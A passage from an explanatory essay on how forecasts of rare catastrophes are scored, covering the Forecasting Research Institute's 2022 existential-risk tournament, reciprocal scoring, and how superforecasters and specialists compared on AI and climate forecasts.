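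None of the five scores concentrates on the probabilities that matter for rare harm. Beta(2,8) puts most of its extra weight on thresholds around 10%. It puts only 1.3% of its total weight on thresholds below 2%, while the Brier score puts 2% there. A company that wanted to train a forecaster for a 2% threshold would need a score weighted towards much lower thresholds, and enough rare events to train on.

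### How tournaments have scored forecasts of catastrophe

The best-known tournament on such risks ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 people 172 questions about dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were specialists and half were "superforecasters". Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

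The organisers could grade short-run forecasts against events, but nobody will know the answers to questions about 2100 for decades. For questions beyond 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants predict both the outcome and the other participants' forecasts. The reward depends on the accuracy of the second prediction, so the organisers can pay it at once.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock made the case for this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They argue that skilled forecasters who can't collude can best predict a careful group's answer by studying the question carefully. They call the method a "silver standard" and want researchers to check it against real outcomes wherever possible.

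They also prefer the log score to the Brier score for tiny probabilities, and oppose weighting the score by how bad each kind of error is. They think forecasters should give their honest probabilities and policymakers should then decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Defenders of proper scoring rules likewise want a monitor's supplier to report honest probabilities and its operator to decide how to weigh the errors.

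Reciprocal scoring rewards shared mistakes. If a group estimates a risk at 0.01% when it is actually 1%, the participant who predicts 0.01% gets the best score.

Superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The specialists' was 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100.

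People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. This doesn't clearly favour the superforecasters, because their advantage came from predicting each other, and they were no better than the specialists at predicting the specialists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

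Waiting for the outcomes would hardly help unless a catastrophe happened. Suppose someone initially thinks the two groups are equally likely to have the right probability. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises the superforecasters' chance of being right from 50% to 50.1%. If 2100 also passes without one, the forecasts for 2100 alone would raise it to only about 53%.

### Whether a good record carries over

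The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

This is weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, which would push any real correlation towards zero. The test also compares accuracy on one set of questions with beliefs about another. Nobody has shown that accuracy on near-term questions predicts accuracy on rare catastrophes, and a direct test would require many catastrophes.

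There is still a reasonable case for using track records. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so their results weren't just luck. On the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did so much worse than the participants that only about 3% of participants would score below them. The median of the participants' forecasts was also more accurate than the typical individual's, by about as much as moving from the middle of the group to the top sixth. A company needs to get its probability from some source, and people who have been overconfident about ordinary events are a poor one.

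The objection is that catastrophe questions differ from the questions on which forecasters built those records. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule would score very well until the first disaster occurred. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

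Superforecasters also did badly at predicting AI progress. They put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, while specialists put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI progress may not be a good reason to trust their higher risk figures. Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may expect more change in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

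Experts also disagree widely with each other, so a company that decided to trust them would still have to choose which ones. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

A good record is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but it can't show whether 1% or 3% is the right probability for a rare harm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest breaking a small probability into a chain of larger ones, some of which people can check. For example, criminals might have a 50% chance of trying to use an AI model for a major attack, a 20% chance of getting past its safeguards if they try, and a 10% chance of succeeding after that, which makes 1% overall. The model's developer could compare the second figure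 with its own tests of the safeguards. The errors also multiply, though, so if each of the three figures should be 44% higher, the answer is about 3%.
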